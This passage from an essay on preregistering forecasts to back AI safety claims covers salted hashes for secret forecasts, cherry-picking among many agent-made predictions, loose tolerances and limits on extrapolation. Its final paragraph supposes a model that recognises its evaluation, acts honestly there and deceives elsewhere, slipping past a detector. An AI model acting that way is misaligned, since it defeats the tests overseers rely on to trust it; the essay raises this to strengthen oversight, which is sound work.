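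Companies also have reasons for secrecy, since a forecast can reveal the size of a model or the date of its release. They can publish a hash of the forecast and reveal the text later. If the forecast is just a percentage, a competitor could hash every value from 0.0 to 100.0 and see which one matches, but adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. The record-keeper still has to see the full text of every forecast in confidence, as a financial auditor sees a company's accounts.

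AI agents could make the number of forecasts a much bigger problem. If an agent registers 1,000 worthless predictions, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, about 50 will succeed, and a company could present those as its record. The record-keeper can prevent this by publishing the total and by allowing only one main prediction for each safety claim, chosen before the test. Hidden test data, like those in the 2020 contest on generalisation, would also make it much harder for agents to rehearse an experiment before registering a prediction, if the agents can't access the data.

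A developer could still guarantee success by setting a wide tolerance. If the invented registration had allowed anything from 60 to 100 per cent, almost any working detector would have passed. Requiring the tolerance to exclude the rival forecast prevents this, but only if the rival is serious. The record-keeper should therefore choose or at least approve the rival, much as referees approve the plan of a registered report. If an honest theorist is too unsure to exclude the rival, her theory isn't ready to support a safety claim, and it is better to learn this before training the model.

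The hardest objection to answer is that a theory can pass every test and then fail on a stronger model. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration doesn't solve this problem, because results may not carry over when conditions change. A registry can limit how far a developer extrapolates. If the successful forecasts each covered a tenfold increase in compute, they would support a claim about the next tenfold increase but not about a model a thousand times larger. Each new model would then need a new forecast, and earlier forecasts would no longer support the claim if the training method changed.

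Even that assumes the next model fails in the same ways as earlier ones. A model that can recognise the institute's test might behave honestly there and deceive people elsewhere in a way the detector misses. The gate for mentions of testing would catch this only if the model wrote down that it suspected a test. A record of past forecasts can't rule out such a change, so a developer would also need safeguards that work when the detector fails, such as limits on what the model can do without a person's approval.
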